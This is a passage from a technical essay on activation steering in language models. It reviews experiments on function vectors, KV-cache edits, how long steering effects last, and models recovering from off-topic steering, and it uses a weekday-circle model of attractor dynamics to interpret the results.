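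The researchers added each vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one, keeping everything else the model had computed in between. They did this for seven vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and seven in Llama-3.1-8B, across four language tasks. In every case, the effect vanished unless the subtraction came late. Much of the effect first survived when they subtracted the vector at blocks 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28 and blocks 18 to 25 of Llama's 32.

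This is evidence against the idea that the first few layers after the vector is added turn it into a separate signal for the task. Such a signal would have remained after the subtraction. Instead, the model kept depending on the added vector for much of its depth. If the steering effect survives subtraction at a late layer, that is less informative, because the model may already have used the vector to choose its answer. Comparison vectors had also begun to affect the answer by that stage.

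The test does not rule out basins, though, because subtracting a vector is itself a push. On a weekday circle with basins, a state pushed 30° from Monday would settle at 51.4°. Subtracting 30° would then move it to 21.4°, inside Monday's basin, and it would return to Monday at 0°. The same happens with any push that moves the state by one day. On a neutral ring, the state would also return to 0°, so subtracting the full push cannot distinguish a neutral ring from one with basins.

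Subtracting only part of the push would distinguish a neutral ring from one with seven basins. If the experimenter subtracted 10°, the state on a neutral ring would move to 20° and the model would answer "Monday". With seven basins, the state would drop to 41.4° and then return to Tuesday.

#### Pushes of natural size

The vectors were also far longer than the activation differences produced by changing the prompt. Shih and colleagues measured the difference at the last token between correct and shuffled prompts. The vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

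They compared several ways of restoring the correct answer, using one task per model. In the table, 100% is the effect of replacing the last token's activation at the steered layer and every later layer with the activation from the correct prompt.

| Change at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation at every later layer | 100% | 100% |
| Correct activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
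| Function vector at full size | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |

A single change of natural size therefore had almost no effect, but repeating the replacement at every layer worked. A single attractor would behave this way if the input kept specifying the state, and the shuffled examples were still in the prompt, where later layers could read them again. But the correct prompt may also differ at other tokens, in ways that replacing one activation cannot reproduce.

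A very large push can work in ways that aren't specific to the task, so the need for one doesn't necessarily indicate a threshold. In Qwen, a function vector for a different task had a slightly larger effect (67%) than the right one, whereas in Llama only the right vector had a substantial effect.

### Changing a state that the model goes on to update

Steering can change a model's answer without changing the stored value. If an experimenter changes the stored day from Friday to Saturday, the model should answer "Tuesday" when the next instruction is "three days later" and "Sunday" when it is "one day later". Steering that only favoured the word "Tuesday" would produce the right answer only for the first instruction.

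Shih and colleagues ran this kind of test on a puzzle with eight states. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write down the state after each move. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activation at the current state's token, left the written token unchanged, and recorded the next state the model wrote.

In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time. After random changes of the same kind, this happened about 2% of the time. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the move, the next state changed to match the new move. The model evidently stored a value that its later computation used.

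The edit's effect also lasted. In one version, the model followed the edited course about 86% of the time at each of the next three states. But it had to write down every new state, so after the first step it could read the changed value from its own text.

In the other version, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. At most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that the direct edit had changed, so two interventions can have similar effects on the answer while changing different parts of the state.

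### From one token to the next

After a token passes through the last layer, its activations can influence later tokens only through the cache or the word the model writes. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested how much steering a model needs when both routes are open. They steered the last token of the prompt, and sometimes the first few tokens of the answer, then stopped.

The experiments covered four models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and five tasks. Three tasks called for safe, positive or polite answers. In the other two, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and give the final answer in a particular format. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and usually did less damage to the model's other abilities.

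The formatting tasks are the most striking because the model had to reason before giving its final answer, and an early push still affected the form of that answer well after the push had ended. In another example, after a push at the last token of a harmful request, the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. In this case, having already written "Sorry" could explain the rest of the refusal.

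Zhu and Zhu also worked out when one strong push can replace several weak ones. Let aᵢ be the weight, before normalization, that an attention head gives to position i. Adding λr to the activation at every position in a set S changes the head's weighted average by

λ (Σ aᵢ over S / Σ aᵢ over all positions) W r,

where W is the matrix that turns an activation into a value. This assumes that the push leaves the weights unchanged. To get the same change from a single position j, the strength there must be

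β = λ (Σ aᵢ over S) / aⱼ.

If five positions get equal weight, one push must be five times as strong as each of the five pushes it replaces. When Zhu and Zhu compared one push with 128 weaker ones, the strength from this formula gave the closest match among the strengths they tested. The match is in the output of attention at one moment, and does not show that the two kinds of steering lead to the same text.

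#### When edits in the cache barely matter

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) measured the cache's contribution separately. The steering was meant to make Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, check its work less often. At paragraph breaks, Vitenko added a vector that made the model less likely to begin the next paragraph with a word such as "Wait". On a standard set of school mathematics problems, this shortened the output by 46% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

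Vitenko then ran the text of 789 steered answers through the model twice, once with the edits and once without, and calculated the ratio of each token's probabilities in the two runs. The median ratio was 793 for tokens immediately after an edit and 1.00 for all the others, which the edits could reach only through the cache. Of the ratios for these other tokens, 99.1% were between 0.8 and 1.2.

The edited cache therefore had little effect on most of the text. But most words in reasoning are easy to predict from the words before them, so their probabilities have little room to change. The remaining 0.9% of tokens is about 22 per answer, and a few of those could matter if they changed the direction of the reasoning.

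#### When one edit in the cache is enough

In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) got large effects from a single edit to the cache. After the model processed the prompt, they changed the keys and values at one position in every layer and did not intervene again. They calculated the change from the difference between prompts whose examples included worked reasoning and prompts whose examples gave only the answers.

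The edit made answers longer in all six models in the main comparison. The average length rose from 156 to 297 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 74 to 294 in SmolLM2-360M, the smallest model. Edits built from different styles of reasoning also changed the form of SmolLM's answers. Answers took the intended form 95% of the time for numbered steps and 90% for analogies, but only 15% for a less common style with bracketed labels.

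No layer processes a cached key or value again, so an edit to one stays exactly as the experimenter left it. By contrast, later layers can amplify or weaken an ordinary push to the residual stream, and steering at every token adds new changes to the effects of old ones. The influence of a cached edit can still fade. If attention were spread evenly, an edited position would supply 1% of the average after 100 tokens and 0.25% after 400.

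### Words, cache or activations

The results of Vitenko and of Belitsky and colleagues are compatible. Vitenko kept the words fixed, while Belitsky and colleagues let the model choose new ones. The edit by Belitsky and colleagues may have mattered mainly at the start, after which the words the model had written sustained the effect. For example, answers in the analogy style began with "Just like", which commits the answer to an analogy. The edits also differed in size and position, and Vitenko's changed only one layer directly.

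Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments cannot distinguish a lasting internal state from the influence of the generated text. A control from *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) can separate the two. In that study, a model wrote about one option under steering and another without it, then chose between them with steering off. The researchers could reprocess the same words without steering and compare the resulting choice with the one based on the original cache.

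For weekdays, an experimenter could steer the model's representation of Monday towards Tuesday in the prompt, let the model write several sentences, then stop steering and ask it what day it is. Processing two sets of words, each with and without steering, gives four runs.

| | Processed without the push | Processed with the push |
|---|---|---|
| Words from an unsteered run | Normal answer | Effect of the cache alone |
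| Words from a steered run | Effect of the words alone | Effect of both |

The effect persists through the cache if the model answers "Tuesday" only in the right-hand column, and through the words if it does so only in the bottom row. The activations at the final question are not a third route, because steering is off by then. Repeating the question after 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens would show how quickly each effect fades.

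The sentences should not name a day, because a written "Tuesday" would preserve the new value by itself.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, found that inserted text was more likely to have a lasting effect when the model could still see it. The experiments fed a model's output back to it for 30 steps and inserted extra text along the way. When the model saw only the last 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens permanently moved 36% of runs away from their original topic or style. When it saw the whole history, 400 tokens did so in about 50% of runs, and 1,500 tokens did so in 75% to 80%.

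Even without any insertion, two runs from the same starting text ended in different groups about 35% of the time. A steering experiment with random sampling needs the same comparison between unsteered runs, or researchers may mistake ordinary variation for a lasting effect.

### When a model resists steering

Sometimes a model returns to its original task while it is still being steered. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability. They strengthened a feature for an unrelated topic at every token of the answer.

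While steered, Llama-3.3-70B once began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, though it still included a stray reference to optics. The model restarted in 7.4% of its answers, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. In the four smaller models, fewer than 1% of answers improved in this way. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart.

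To find features involved in these recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues then compared the model's activity on answers that matched their questions with its activity on answers to other questions, and found 26 features that differed. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features of similar strength did not reduce recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to the behaviour, but most of it remains without them.

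These recoveries differ from a passive return to an attractor. If an attractor removed 20% of a displacement at each token and an experimenter added 10° every time, the state would climb to 50°, where the pull and the push balance, and stay there rather than move off topic for a paragraph and then suddenly come back. The recoveries also begin with a written correction, which a passive return does not require.

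The text itself can trigger the correction. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the off-topic opening of a steered answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time. Continued steering made recovery harder. The steered model restarted 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 95% of the unsteered model's.

Reading its own words only partly explains how the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The steered model scored 8.7 for relevance with no helpful text before it, 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after its own correction. The correction may be more useful context than ordinary text, or it may activate other mechanisms that oppose the steering. Telling the model to stop and return to the subject after going off topic also raised the restart rate to 31.7%.

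### Choosing how to steer

The best way to steer a state depends on its kind of stability. Suppose we want to move the state from Monday to Wednesday, at 102.9°.

- **Seven basins:** any push between 77.1° and 128.6° will do, because the state then settles at Wednesday. A smaller push leaves it at Monday or Tuesday, however long the experimenter waits.
- **A neutral ring:** a single push of 102.9° is enough, but it has to be accurate. Repeating it would take the state on to Friday.
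- **A single attractor at Monday:** the push has to continue. If 20% of the displacement fades at each token, the experimenter must add 20.6° every time to hold the state at Wednesday.

Steering from English to Chinese fits the first case best, since the useful strength depends on each token's threshold. Refusal may need only one push because the model's first words then determine how it continues. Vitenko's method relies on repetition, as the third case does, but for a different reason. The model makes a new choice at every paragraph break, and earlier edits have little influence on it. The repeated push kept its effect in a test of up to 50 paragraphs. In paragraphs 31 to 50, 47% of unsteered paragraphs began with an expression of doubt, compared with none of the steered ones.

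Basins may also differ in size, so a push that works in one direction could fail in the other. Akarlar (2026) looked for this in Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, by sampling correct and false answers to the same prompts. Replacing one activation in a correct run with one from a false run led to a false answer in up to 87.5% of trials. The reverse replacement led to a correct answer in at most 33.3%.

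But the difference may not come from the basins. Only 10.4% of fresh answers to these prompts were correct, and none of the control tests started from a correct run, so many of the correct runs might have gone wrong anyway. Akarlar also reports that the correction rate rose from 12.5% to 33.3% when the replacement continued for four tokens. But a single replacement at the same layer and token gave 29.2% in another part of the study, and each figure came from only 24 trials.

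Most of these experiments steered refusal, language, topic or style, none of which is cyclic. The puzzle used by Shih and colleagues is the closest to a cyclic case, because repeating some of its moves four times returns it to its starting state. But they changed only one bit of that state, and a bit has no intermediate values where it could settle after a push. *Spokes, not a Ring* steered weekdays along the circle at an early layer and found steps, which are evidence for thresholds over a neutral ring. That experiment measured the effect within the same sentence, so it doesn't show how long a steered weekday would last once the model began to write.
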